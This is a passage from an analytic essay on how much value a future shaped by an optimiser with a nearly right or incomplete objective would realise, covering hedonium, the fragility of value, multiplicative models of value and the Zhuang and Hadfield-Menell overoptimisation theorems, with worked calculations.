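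Many participants also fail to imagine the scenario as described. About 34% of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected one of its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. He thought another 10% had added details the scenario didn't include, although he counted people who found the machine unnatural among them, and that is close to one of Nozick's own reasons. These errors can't explain the whole result. If we discard all 44% of the refusals and keep everyone who agreed to plug in, 47 of every 100 original participants still refuse and 16 accept, so about three quarters of those remaining prefer reality.

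Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, is a stronger explanation. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, argues that it accounts for the usual reaction to Nozick's machine, so the reaction isn't evidence that people value contact with reality. Researchers can test for the bias by telling people they already live in a machine and asking whether they want to leave. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, report that this reversal "massively" changes people's judgements. They also deny that the vast majority prefer reality in scenarios free of such biases.

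This weakens the case against hedonism but doesn't show that hedonism is true. If an unbiased test divided people evenly, half would still be giving up pleasure for the sake of reality. The experiments also didn't test people's views on hedonium. Someone who would stay in a machine with simulated friends and a simulated career may still think that a universe of simple bliss lacks most of what is good.

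### The opposite mistake

People who reject hedonium could make an equally large mistake if hedonism is true. They might fill the universe with long, happy lives full of friendship, art, striving and discovery, and use up resources that could have produced far more pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a possible "tremendous waste". They also point out that a future can lose most of its potential value without making its inhabitants discontented. Nobody in either the rich civilisation or a universe of hedonium would miss what the other contained.

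Suppose hedonium produces a thousand times as much pleasure per unit of resources as rich lives do. The table compares two universes, one made only of hedonium and the other only of rich lives, with the better one set at 1. The middle column assumes that pleasure makes up a fifth of the value of a rich life, that the values of different goods add up, and that hedonium contains only pleasure. The last column assumes that pleasure without other goods is worth so little that hedonium has 1% of the value of rich lives.

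| Universe | Only pleasure matters | Several goods matter and their values add up | Pleasure is worth little without other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rich lives | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1 |

In the middle column, a unit of resources spent on rich lives has a value of 1, of which pleasure contributes 0.2. The same unit spent on hedonium has a value of 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. A pluralist who adds up the goods therefore prefers hedonium almost as strongly as a hedonist does. Believing that friendship and knowledge also matter does not by itself imply that a universe of pure pleasure would be a disaster.

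A pluralist can avoid this result by holding that extra pleasure adds less and less value, or that pleasure needs other goods to have much value, as Yudkowsky's intuition about discovery suggests. Or one might concentrate the other goods too, by arranging matter to produce a thousand times as much friendship or knowledge as ordinary lives do. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* notes that people sometimes use the broader word "utilitronium" for whatever state is the ultimate bearer of value, which need not be pleasure.

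The best future might still be repetitive. On a linear view, each large enough region of space and time adds to the total value independently of the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that one arrangement must be the most efficient at producing value, and that the best future repeats it as often as possible. The universe would be monotonous if that arrangement were a blissful region the size of a sugar cube, but if it were a planet that lasts for an epoch, each copy could contain a whole history of art and friendship. Anyone who objects to the copying itself has to care about differences between distant regions, which makes the value of one region depend on what the others contain.

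On bounded views the mistake may lose very little value, because quantity can make up for inefficiency. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies. With the numbers above, rich lives in all of them would produce as much pleasure as hedonium in 20 million. If 20 million galaxies of hedonium would already come close to the upper limit on value, a hedonist with a bounded view has almost no reason to regret the rich civilisation.

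### How much better is the best use of resources?

The factor of a thousand was an assumption, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think differences of this kind are likely. They argue that value-efficiency is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are so much better than the rest that they account for much of the total value.

If the values of a thousand possible uses of resources were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about half would be at least half as good as the best, and the average would be about 0.5. If instead the best had a value of 1, the second-best a half, the third a third, and so on down to a thousandth, only two would be at least half as good as the best, and the average would be about 0.0075. If the true distribution is like the second one, a civilisation that uses its resources in an ordinary way would lose more than 99% of the achievable value on a linear view.

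Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence comes partly from other fat-tailed distributions, such as wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. For the value of experiences, they quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought were worth ten years of life, or perhaps all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would really have made the trade. But they add that the two men had similar brains, and very different minds might be capable of far better experiences.

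They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, whose 2023 paper *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* proposed that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 Gómez-Emilsson and Percy paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe the most and second most pleasurable experiences they could remember and say how many times as intense the first was. They asked the same about pain. After they removed 13 likely bots or careless answers, 97 people remained. In the cleaned sample of 77 answers about pleasure, the median ratio was 2, the mean was 6 and the highest was 99. At the median ratio, six or seven steps would cover a hundredfold range. Simulated answers also fitted the data better when the experiences came from a fat-tailed distribution than from a normal one.

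These numbers may be unreliable. The same people also rated their experiences from 0 to 10. The median scores were 9.6 for the best pleasure and 8.5 for the second best, which would make the best only about 1.13 times as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences into the top of the scale. People may also have no reliable way to tell that one joy was twice as intense as another. Of the 77 people in the cleaned pleasure sample, 13 gave their second-best experience a higher score than their best. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the study a pilot, acknowledge that people may exaggerate, and recommend a larger survey.

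Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only how much human experiences vary in intensity, while the argument depends on how much value different uses of matter and energy produce. Intense pleasure might take proportionally more energy, in which case it would produce no more value per unit of energy. The survey suggests that we shouldn't assume a narrow range, but it can't establish whether hedonium would be ten times or a billion times as efficient as a happy human life.

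Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that even if one is only unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, the distribution one should expect is fat-tailed too, because the extreme values remain possible. This is true, but it doesn't show that ordinary uses have a tiny share of the achievable value. If the two distributions in the example get equal weight, the average use has an expected share of (0.5 + 0.0075)/2, or about 0.25. The figure approaches 0.0075 only if one gives the fat-tailed case much more weight, perhaps because its best use would be so much better in absolute terms. People also don't choose uses at random. A civilisation that tries to give its members wonderful lives has already avoided most of the worthless uses.

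### What the optimiser must know about happiness

Even if hedonism is true, the optimiser has to aim at real happiness, and philosophers disagree about what that is. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen asks whether all pleasures are one kind of thing that we can rank on a single scale. He finds intuitions on both sides and concludes that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of a dimension along which experiences vary. Nozick thought a feeling was pleasurable if one wanted it partly for how it felt, without claiming that all such feelings share a quality.

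These theories of pleasure mostly agree about which experiences are pleasant for people today. They would disagree about the minds that an optimiser would create if it could design them from scratch. If the optimiser's theory were that a sensation is pleasant whenever the subject wants to be feeling it, the most efficient solution might be trillions of simple minds that want a brief, dull sensation and get it. Someone who thinks that pleasure is a particular kind of feeling may find none in those minds. An optimiser that used the particular-feeling theory could produce that feeling in minds that don't want anything, and someone who thinks that pleasure requires wanting would see the same kind of failure.

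The optimiser also has to identify which physical systems are conscious. A machine that maximises activity in pleasure centres might build small circuits that copy the pattern of activity using very few resources. If the circuits feel nothing, the result is worth no more to a hedonist than paperclips. A system that maximised the intensity of feeling, without distinguishing pleasure from pain, might make dolorium, which would be worse still. If Shulman is right that pain can be as intense per joule as pleasure, a universe of dolorium is as far below 0 as a universe of hedonium is above it.

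Suppose an optimiser has a 70% chance of being right on each of three independent questions, namely which systems are conscious, what pleasure is, and how pleasures compare. If any error leaves no pleasure, then even someone who is certain that hedonism is true, and who values a universe of hedonium at 1, should value the optimiser's future at 0.7³, or about 0.34, in expectation. If one error in ten instead produces dolorium, valued at −1, the expected value falls to about 0.28.

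## Does leaving out one value lose most of the rest?

A happiness optimiser ignores every good except one. Designers who wanted to avoid that mistake might list everything they thought worthwhile but forget one item. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the resulting future could be almost worthless, even though the objective was nearly complete.

### Premises and conclusion

Yudkowsky's conclusion is that a future will "contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. It must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people improve their morals. He doesn't give the full argument, because he thinks that even a summary would take more than a day and would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts. One can still reconstruct the main steps:

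1. Valuable things appear only when a goal system that values them acts to create them.
2. Human values have several dimensions, which most possible minds would not share.
3. For more than one of these dimensions, losing that dimension alone makes the future nearly worthless.
4. A goal system that did not inherit human values in detail would almost certainly lack at least one such dimension.
5. Therefore, a future that such a goal system shaped would almost certainly be nearly worthless.

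The first premise is false as a claim about history. Natural selection values nothing, yet it produced creatures that love each other and make discoveries, and Yudkowsky himself calls its stupidity "morally miraculous". A defender can restrict the premise to powerful optimisers, which leave few resources for anything they don't value. The estimates for the paperclip universe support this weaker version, since they include only a small share for minds the machine created as byproducts.

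The second premise may seem parochial. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who would gladly leave the galaxy to agents quite unlike us, as long as they found great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky would be glad too, even if he could never understand their lives. But he thinks the wish for a strange and wonderful future is itself a human value, and that a paperclip maximiser would do nothing to bring such a future about. If an optimiser destroyed everyone who had this wish, nobody would be left who wanted to restore it.

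The third premise is the fragility of value, which people often confuse with its complexity. *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, treats them as separate claims. It quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These goods often go together in everyday life, so weakly pursuing one may also bring others. A weak happiness optimiser might give people a little more freedom, because that usually makes them a little happier. A powerful one would fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, because that is a more effective method.

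Such a list makes value complex, but value is fragile only if small errors in the list lose much of the value. The entry's example is an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. An AI with only 950 of those bytes might realise 0% of the value instead of 95%. A long specification doesn't imply such a loss. If true utility were the sum of a thousand equally important goods, a full description would be long, but an optimiser that left out fifty of them would still realise at least 95% of the value.

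Yudkowsky says that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all value, not that every omission would. The fourth premise therefore depends on how many dimensions are essential and how many the optimiser misses. If, for illustration, three of twenty dimensions are essential, an optimiser that misses one at random has a 15% chance of missing an essential one. If it misses five, the chance of missing at least one essential dimension is about 60%. The conclusion is therefore much more plausible for a system that knows little about human values than for one that has learned nearly all of them.

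### Three things an optimiser might leave out

The essay tests the third premise with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one.

One of these minds is the unconscious discoverer mentioned earlier, which places no value on subjective experience. Yudkowsky thinks a universe without witnesses might as well not exist. This is the most convincing of his cases, because so many other goods seem to need experience. An unconscious being can't be happy, and its friendships would be imitations at best. Omitting experience therefore removes much of Frankena's list. Some value might remain on an objective-list theory that counts knowledge nobody is aware of, but even its supporters would probably regard the loss as enormous.

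Another mind knows which feelings humans enjoy most, but not that those feelings should correspond to anything real. It feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky says that the future would be good if the mind pursued both the feelings and the things they are about. This is Nozick's experience machine on a cosmic scale, and people's refusal to plug in is some evidence that such a future lacks something important. But it doesn't show that life in the machine is worth nothing. Someone who thinks a future of these deluded minds is 1% as good as the best feasible future has to prefer a 2% chance of the best feasible future, with a 98% chance of extinction, to a guaranteed future of deluded minds. Many people who would never enter the machine would also reject that gamble, which implies that they think the deluded minds' future is at least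 2% as good as the best feasible one.

The remaining mind lacks boredom. It finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Nobody in this future is bored, so if it is bad, the reason must be that repeating a good experience adds little value. The share of value this future realises depends greatly on how much each repeat adds. Suppose the mind has the experience 10²⁰ times. If each repeat is worth half as much as the original, the total is about half of what 10²⁰ equally good new experiences would be worth. If the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total is worth only about 47 new experiences, which is practically zero as a share of 10²⁰.

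It also matters who has the repeated experience. Watching a film for the hundredth time is worth little to one person, but a hundred people can each see it for the first time. If the replays occur in separate minds that know nothing of each other, the usual reason for disliking repetition doesn't apply. Moorhouse and MacAskill include a lack of diversity among the ways a future could go wrong without anyone noticing. If diversity matters morally, a future of almost identical lives might lose nearly all its value, even if each life is as good as a life can be. On a linear view, however, copying the best arrangement loses nothing. That view is incompatible with Yudkowsky's verdict on the replayed experience, unless the experience is too small or too simple to be the best arrangement.

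### How much novelty do people want?

Yudkowsky gives a fuller account in *In Praise of Boredom*, which lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do the most damage. We don't want to get bored of everything we repeat, such as breathing or changing our beliefs when the evidence changes. Someone who got bored of the latter might start believing things without evidence. Yudkowsky suggests that we should seek novelty somewhere between these basic habits and superficial details, in activities that can teach us something new. Playing one level of a video game forever doesn't do this, even if the colours of the pixels change slightly each time.

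An optimiser could include a value called boredom and still get it wrong. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are satisfied by tiny changes of colour and would seem to us to do the same thing over and over. Other aliens might need so much novelty that they never played a game long enough to get good at it. We would find their civilisation chaotic, and they might see no reason to look at more than one day of one human life.

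Several readers thought he had described his own tastes. One commenter pointed out that many people happily use the same winning approach year after year and want a new car mainly because it shows status. Another noted that some people can enjoy the same racing game thousands of times, and many like bowling, so giving them ever more complex games would waste energy. A third saw no reason to avoid a universe of pure pleasure once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

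Some experimental evidence also suggests that people overestimate how dull repetition is. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The predictions were too low, even when enjoyment did decline. We should therefore be suspicious of our immediate reaction to a repetitive future. But enjoying a film twice is very different from replaying one experience forever, and a study of enjoyment can't establish whether variety has value apart from enjoyment.

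### Would any optimiser seek variety?

If boredom is useful, perhaps any intelligent optimiser will develop it, and we needn't worry about leaving it out. Every agent with incomplete knowledge has to choose between using the best option it knows (exploitation) and trying others that might be better (exploration). An agent that never explored could be stuck with a bad method for billions of years. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, a psychology paper, proposes that human boredom is an adaptive signal for managing this trade-off.

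A critic made the same objection in LessWrong's discussion of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper. The critic argued that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom while most of their options remain unexplored. Another participant asked whether this was like saying that efficient optimisers feel hunger if they have to eat to live. The comparison is a good one, because a machine can test new methods without wanting novelty for its own sake, just as it can refuel when its tank is low without being hungry.

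Yudkowsky's main reply in *In Praise of Boredom* is that useful exploration runs out, as does the paperclip maximiser's research described earlier. An agent that values novelty keeps exploring after that.

A simple calculation shows how little exploration might be necessary. Suppose a maximiser has a million days. On each day it can either test a new method, which produces nothing that day, or use the best method it has found. Suppose also that the methods' daily yields are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k tests, the best yield it has found will be k/(k + 1) on average, so it can expect a total output of

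(1,000,000 − k) × k/(k + 1)

This is highest when k is about 999. The maximiser would explore for 0.1% of the time and repeat itself for the rest. If it had a trillion days, it would test about a million methods, which would take up only 0.0001% of the time. A longer future justifies more exploration in total, but a smaller fraction of the future is interesting.

The calculation assumes that the world doesn't change and that yields have an upper limit. In a competitive future, rivals could keep changing the world so that old methods stop working, which is a good reason to expect continued exploration. An optimiser that controls everything has no rivals left. Mathematics might also offer an endless supply of hard problems, since no single procedure can solve all of them, but an optimiser has no reason to work on them unless the solutions would help it achieve its goal.

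Even endless exploration would not replace the value the designers left out. A paperclip maximiser explores ways of making paperclips, and a mind that replays its favourite experience might explore ways of replaying it with fewer resources. Neither would create new kinds of art or friendship. The psychological paper on boredom is compatible with this reply, because it suggests that seeking information may have come to be valued for its own sake through evolution or development. If so, humans now want novelty even when it isn't useful, but a machine with a different history may not.

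### What happens when goods add, multiply or do something in between

The three imagined minds don't show how much value is lost in general when one good is left out, because that depends on how well other goods can substitute for it. Economists often describe substitution with a simple function, which can serve as an illustration here. None of the works discussed so far contains this calculation, and nobody knows the correct value of the function's main parameter.

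Suppose there are n goods and a fixed budget B, and that an optimiser spends sᵢ on good i. Let true utility be

u = (s₁ʳ + s₂ʳ + … + sₙʳ)^(1/r)

where r is greater than 0 and at most 1. When r = 1, the goods simply add up, and a unit of one is a perfect substitute for a unit of another. The lower r is, the worse they are as substitutes. Doubling the budget always doubles the achievable utility, as a linear view requires.

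When r is below 1, the best plan spends B/n on each good. Each term in the brackets is then (B/n)ʳ, and there are n of them, so

u = (n × (B/n)ʳ)^(1/r) = B × n^((1−r)/r)

An optimiser that spends everything on one good gets u = B. Dividing this by the maximum gives its share of value:

share = n^(−(1−r)/r)

If the optimiser instead divides the budget equally among all but one of the goods, its share is ((n − 1)/n)^((1−r)/r). The table shows both results for ten goods. The last row uses the geometric mean of the ten amounts (the tenth root of their product), so that doubling the budget still doubles utility.

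| How the ten goods combine | Optimiser pursues only one good | Optimiser leaves out only one good |
|---|---|---|
| They add up (r = 1) | 100% | 100% |
| r = 0.9 | 77% | 99% |
| r = 0.5 | 10% | 90% |
| r = 0.2 | 0.01% | 66% |
| They multiply | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out one good can lose little value even when pursuing only one good loses most of it. At r = 0.5, an optimiser for happiness alone loses 90% of the achievable value, while one that omits only friendship loses 10%. The second optimiser loses more than half only if r is below about 0.13. So an argument that a happiness optimiser would waste most of the universe doesn't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that leaving out one value can lose most of the value of the future.

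Leaving a good out is also much worse than giving it too little weight. Suppose the optimiser that left out friendship now spends 1% of the budget on it and 11% on each of the other nine goods. Its share of the achievable value rises from 66% to 91% at r = 0.2, and from 0% to 87% if the goods multiply. On these assumptions, omitting a good entirely can lose much or all of the value, but giving it even a little of the budget preserves most of it.

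In the example from Neth described earlier, utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and each additional unit of either takes more resources than the last, since 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. An optimiser for happiness alone reaches a utility of about 4.25 out of a possible 6.64, or 64% if the state without any happiness or beauty counts as zero. It loses value because each additional unit of happiness takes twice the resources of the one before, whereas the first units of beauty would have taken few.

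This optimiser's share shrinks as resources grow. If the limit were two million instead of 20, the best state would be worth about 39.9 and the optimiser's about 20.9, which is 53%. As the limit grows further, the share approaches one half, and with ten such goods it would approach one tenth. An objective that works tolerably well with a small budget may waste a larger fraction of the possible value when the optimiser controls a galaxy.

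The share also depends on how true utility values gambles. Neth considers a bounded version of the example in which true utility is 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order as x + y but levels off at 1. With the empty state as the zero point again, the happiness optimiser gets about 97% of the achievable value. If true utility were the product xy, the optimiser would get nothing, because it leaves no beauty.

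Leaving out a value sometimes loses nothing. In another of Neth's examples, resources limit x + y to 5 and true utility is x + 2y. An optimiser that ignores x and maximises y reaches the best possible state, because a unit of resources always adds more utility when spent on y. One that ignores y and maximises x gets only half as much. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post from the research group Dovetail Research, points out that even an objective that includes every attribute can fail, because optimising it may sacrifice one attribute completely if it trades attributes off at the wrong rates.

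### The future as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value is closer to multiplicative than additive. In their model, the value of a future is the product of several relatively independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and a future of happy, diverse drones designed to obey could fall far short because it lacks autonomy. If four factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.01, their average is about 0.8, but their product is only 0.01.

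Their toy version draws each factor at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and multiplies them. With five factors, the expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, and three quarters of futures have a value of 0.034 or less. At the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future in this model, the value is about 0.48. At the 99.99th percentile, their usual definition, it would be about 0.64.

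The next table shows how much the result depends on multiplying the factors, by keeping the same kind of factors but changing the rule for combining them. It uses the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future, and "mostly great" again means more than half as good as that. Only the expected value in the first row comes from the essay; the other figures are additional calculations.

| How the five factors combine | Expected value | Best feasible value | Chance of a mostly great future |
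|---|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Product, all factors always equal | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Geometric mean, independent factors | 0.40 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Average, independent factors | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

The product and the geometric mean rank futures in the same order, and both are zero whenever any factor is zero. Yet a mostly great future is more than fifty times as likely with the geometric mean, because the two measures compare gambles differently. When all five factors are 0.5, the product is about 0.03, so this future is as good as a 3% chance of a perfect future and a 97% chance of a worthless one. The geometric mean is 0.5, which makes the same future as good as an even chance of either. Defending the small numbers in the first row therefore requires showing both that every factor is necessary and that people should accept very risky gambles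 to escape a future that is mediocre in every respect.

### Is multiplication plausible?

Multiplication is natural when the factors describe the size and quality of the same thing. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the value of a population is the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing. A galaxy of beings with no wellbeing is therefore worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give total utilitarianism as an example of multiplication for this reason. It doesn't follow that happiness, freedom and diversity multiply with one another, since a total utilitarian may think only happiness matters.

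One of their two analogies is with wealth. Wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, as one would expect if many factors multiplied to produce it, and people who do well on every factor are hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But this is evidence about what causes wealth, and the causes of a single good can multiply even if value is not a product of several goods.

The other, closer analogy is someone with loving relationships, plenty of money and good physical health who suffers from severe depression. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this person's wellbeing might be much closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives today. This seems right, and it suggests that adding up separate scores for health, money and relationships would be a mistake. However, a median life may still be well worth living. If so, the one missing factor has removed much of the achievable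 wellbeing but still left a substantial amount. Depression also makes it harder to enjoy the other goods, so part of the loss may come from having less of them.

A rule that mixes multiplication and addition fits Yudkowsky's cases better than pure multiplication, because it would explain why leaving out some values loses everything and leaving out others loses only part. Let c be the degree to which a future contains conscious experience, and let k, f and b stand for knowledge, friendship and beauty. True utility might be c × (k + f + b). If c is zero, everything is lost, but if the three goods are equally valuable, a future without knowledge keeps two thirds of its value. It is difficult to decide which goods belong outside the brackets. The case for putting experience there is strong. The case for contact with reality is weaker, because a happy life based on a deception still seems better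 than no life at all. Novelty may belong outside the brackets for a single mind but not for a universe of separate ones.

A single flaw can also ruin a future even if values add rather than multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that today's world is a continuing catastrophe according to many moral views, though for different reasons. On some religious views, most people follow the wrong faith, while environmentalists object to the destruction of ecosystems. The essay gives most attention to farming, which causes tens of billions of animals to live in misery every year. That harm may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Addition is enough to explain this, because an enormous harm cancels an enormous benefit. Such examples support the claim that the future is easy to spoil, but they don't show whether goods multiply.

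Our intuitions about missing goods may also be unreliable. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for an ideal society to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to improvements in one's life and then want more. They suggest that futures just within reach look almost perfect now, but that people living in them would soon notice how much was still missing. The same tendency could lead us to exaggerate how much a missing good matters. Someone who reads about a happy universe without novelty thinks mostly about novelty, because the description draws attention to it, and may give too little weight to everything the universe still contains.

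### Are the factors independent?

In the table, the chance of a mostly great future rises from 0.6% if the five factors are independent to 13% if they are all equal. Real factors would lie somewhere in between, because some causes affect many of them at once. A society that reflects carefully on its values, for example, is more likely to get both freedom and the treatment of digital minds right than one that settles its values without reflection. But factors that compete for resources would tend to move in opposite directions, making it rarer for all of them to be high.

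The number of factors also depends partly on how one describes the future. If one splits wellbeing into physical and mental wellbeing and gives each a uniform distribution, the expected value of the future halves, although nothing about the future has changed. With ten factors instead of five, the expected value would be about 0.001. Anyone who uses the model to estimate a share therefore has to explain why these are the right factors to count, and why each is as likely to be near 0 as near 1.

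Random draws are a poor description of a narrow optimiser, which would push the factors it cares about as high as it could. Suppose it makes four factors perfect and leaves the fifth at 0.5. The product is then 0.5, which is better than 99.9% of the futures in the toy model and about 78% of the best feasible value of 0.64. If perfecting the other four reduces the fifth to 0.01, the product is 0.01, less than 2% of the best feasible value. Under the product rule, the damage from leaving out a value therefore depends mostly on whether the optimiser leaves that value alone or reduces it to increase the others.

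## Does a nearly right objective give a nearly right future?

A system that learned about human values from millions of examples would be unlikely to leave out friendship or novelty altogether. It would probably make subtler mistakes, such as giving friendship slightly too little weight or misjudging a few strange futures that resembled none of the examples. Whether such mistakes can also lose most of the future's value depends on what "nearly right" means.

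In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that a nearly right objective would lose all the value of a good future. She points out that the usual examples of fragility involve someone who tries to write down a definition of value and leaves out boredom or consciousness, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many pictures of faces also makes imperfect faces, but most of them look very much like faces. Grace expects that a system that learned what human flourishing looks like in many situations would likewise get much closer than a hand-written definition. Even a written definition might come close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

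Grace doesn't think either method would capture human values exactly, but she thinks slightly wrong values might still produce a "wondrous utopia", just not the best one imaginable. This could be true even if value is fragile, because a wondrous future can have a tiny share of the achievable value, as the common-sense utopia does on a linear view.

### Approximation and generalisation

A simple piece of mathematics supports Grace. Write u for true utility and û for the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than e in any feasible state. Let m be the state that maximises true utility and p the state that maximises the proxy. Then:

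u(p) ≥ û(p) − e ≥ û(m) − e ≥ u(m) − 2e

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is never wrong by more than e. The middle step holds because p has the highest proxy score. A system that maximises the proxy therefore loses at most 2e. If the best future is worth 1 and e is 0.05, the system will produce a future worth at least 0.9. In the worst case, the proxy scores the best future 0.05 too low and a future worth 0.9 too high by the same amount, so both score 0.95.

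A proxy can lose most of the value only if it is badly wrong somewhere, but developers can check it only in situations they can observe or imagine, and a powerful optimiser can create others. Suppose that true utility is x − x²/20, where x is the amount of novelty in people's lives. More novelty improves lives until x = 10. Beyond that, people have so much that they never get good at anything, and at x = 20 their lives are no better than with none. A system trained on situations where x is between 0 and 1 learns the proxy x, which is never wrong by more than 0.05 in those situations. If the system has the resources to raise x as far as 20, it will, and true utility will be 0 instead of the achievable 5.

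The system in this example approximates well but generalises badly, because its rule stops working outside the situations it learned from. On a linear view, nearly all the value lies outside those situations, so what the system learned from small futures has to remain true of enormous ones. If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, a proxy that scored everything between extinction and that utopia as 0 would be wrong by at most 0.0001. Testing it in that range would reveal almost nothing about how well it scores futures in the other 99.99% of the scale.

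Generalisation also matters for Grace's comparison with faces. A program that generates faces usually produces typical ones, whereas a maximiser would search all possible images for the one with the highest score. When researchers adjust an image to activate part of a neural network as strongly as possible, without constraining it to look natural, they often get what looks to people like meaningless noise. So a system's ability to produce a good typical face is weak evidence that its highest-scoring face would be good. Richer data might help, since a system that could touch and move objects as well as see them would probably acquire concepts more like ours, but it is less clear what the equivalent data about values would be.

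### Attributes that the proxy ignores

A system might generalise badly because it ignores something that was never scarce during training. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem mathematically. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and true utility rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so at some point having more of one attribute means having less of another.

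A human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world little by little until the proxy is as high as possible. The model includes no other details of how the robot works, so the results don't depend on the robot's method.

Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its floor. To see why, suppose one such attribute is still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy tracks. The proxy would then be higher, so the supposed final state can't have been the best one for the robot.

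Neth observes that the proof only requires the proxy to increase with the attributes it tracks, and that true utility can take any form. The theorem therefore also applies to proxies that are only correlated with what people care about. If the proxy is smiles, for example, happiness still falls to its minimum. This helps explain why a correlation can disappear as soon as someone optimises for the proxy.

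The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that every attribute uses up resources the robot could devote to its proxy. In reality, some attributes contribute more to the proxy than they use up. For example, a website owner who cares only about advertising revenue has a reason to keep users content enough to come back. An optimiser would keep such an attribute above its floor for as long as it was useful, just as a paperclip maximiser would keep doing research. But it would have no reason to preserve a useful attribute that it could replace with something that took fewer resources.

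Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and limits on users' attention and screen space cap the sum of their squares at 100. The designers use only revenue and quality as their proxy, because revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises, then levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern for every possible pair of attributes.

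The table shows one possible path, in which revenue stays equal to quality and diversity stays equal to wellbeing. The starting levels are also assumptions.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

This is overoptimisation, in which the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. The last step increases the proxy by only 1% but reduces true utility by about 12%. Still, the final state has 71% of the highest possible utility, if we count a state with none of the four attributes as zero. Squares are never negative, so pushing wellbeing below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them, and so the system would not go further.

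### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 describes when the loss can be unlimited. Its main condition, which Neth calls Compactness, concerns the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given level of true utility. For any such level, the set of these states must be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or lowers true utility below that level. The floors are not part of this condition.

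If Compactness holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimisation ends at or below that level. Compactness is also necessary for this result.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. For any level of utility, say −1,000, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the robot can slightly lower an ignored attribute and raise one that the proxy tracks, provided the ignored attribute isn't already at its floor. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of −1,000 or more. A robot that fully maximises the proxy must therefore end up in a state with utility below −1,000.

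In the earlier example with happiness and beauty, the happiness optimiser reached a happiness of about 4.25 when beauty had a floor of 0. If beauty could fall without limit, happiness would approach but never exceed 4.32. The optimiser would therefore accept any amount of ugliness for less than 0.08 extra units of happiness. With a floor of −10, true utility would end at about −5.7.

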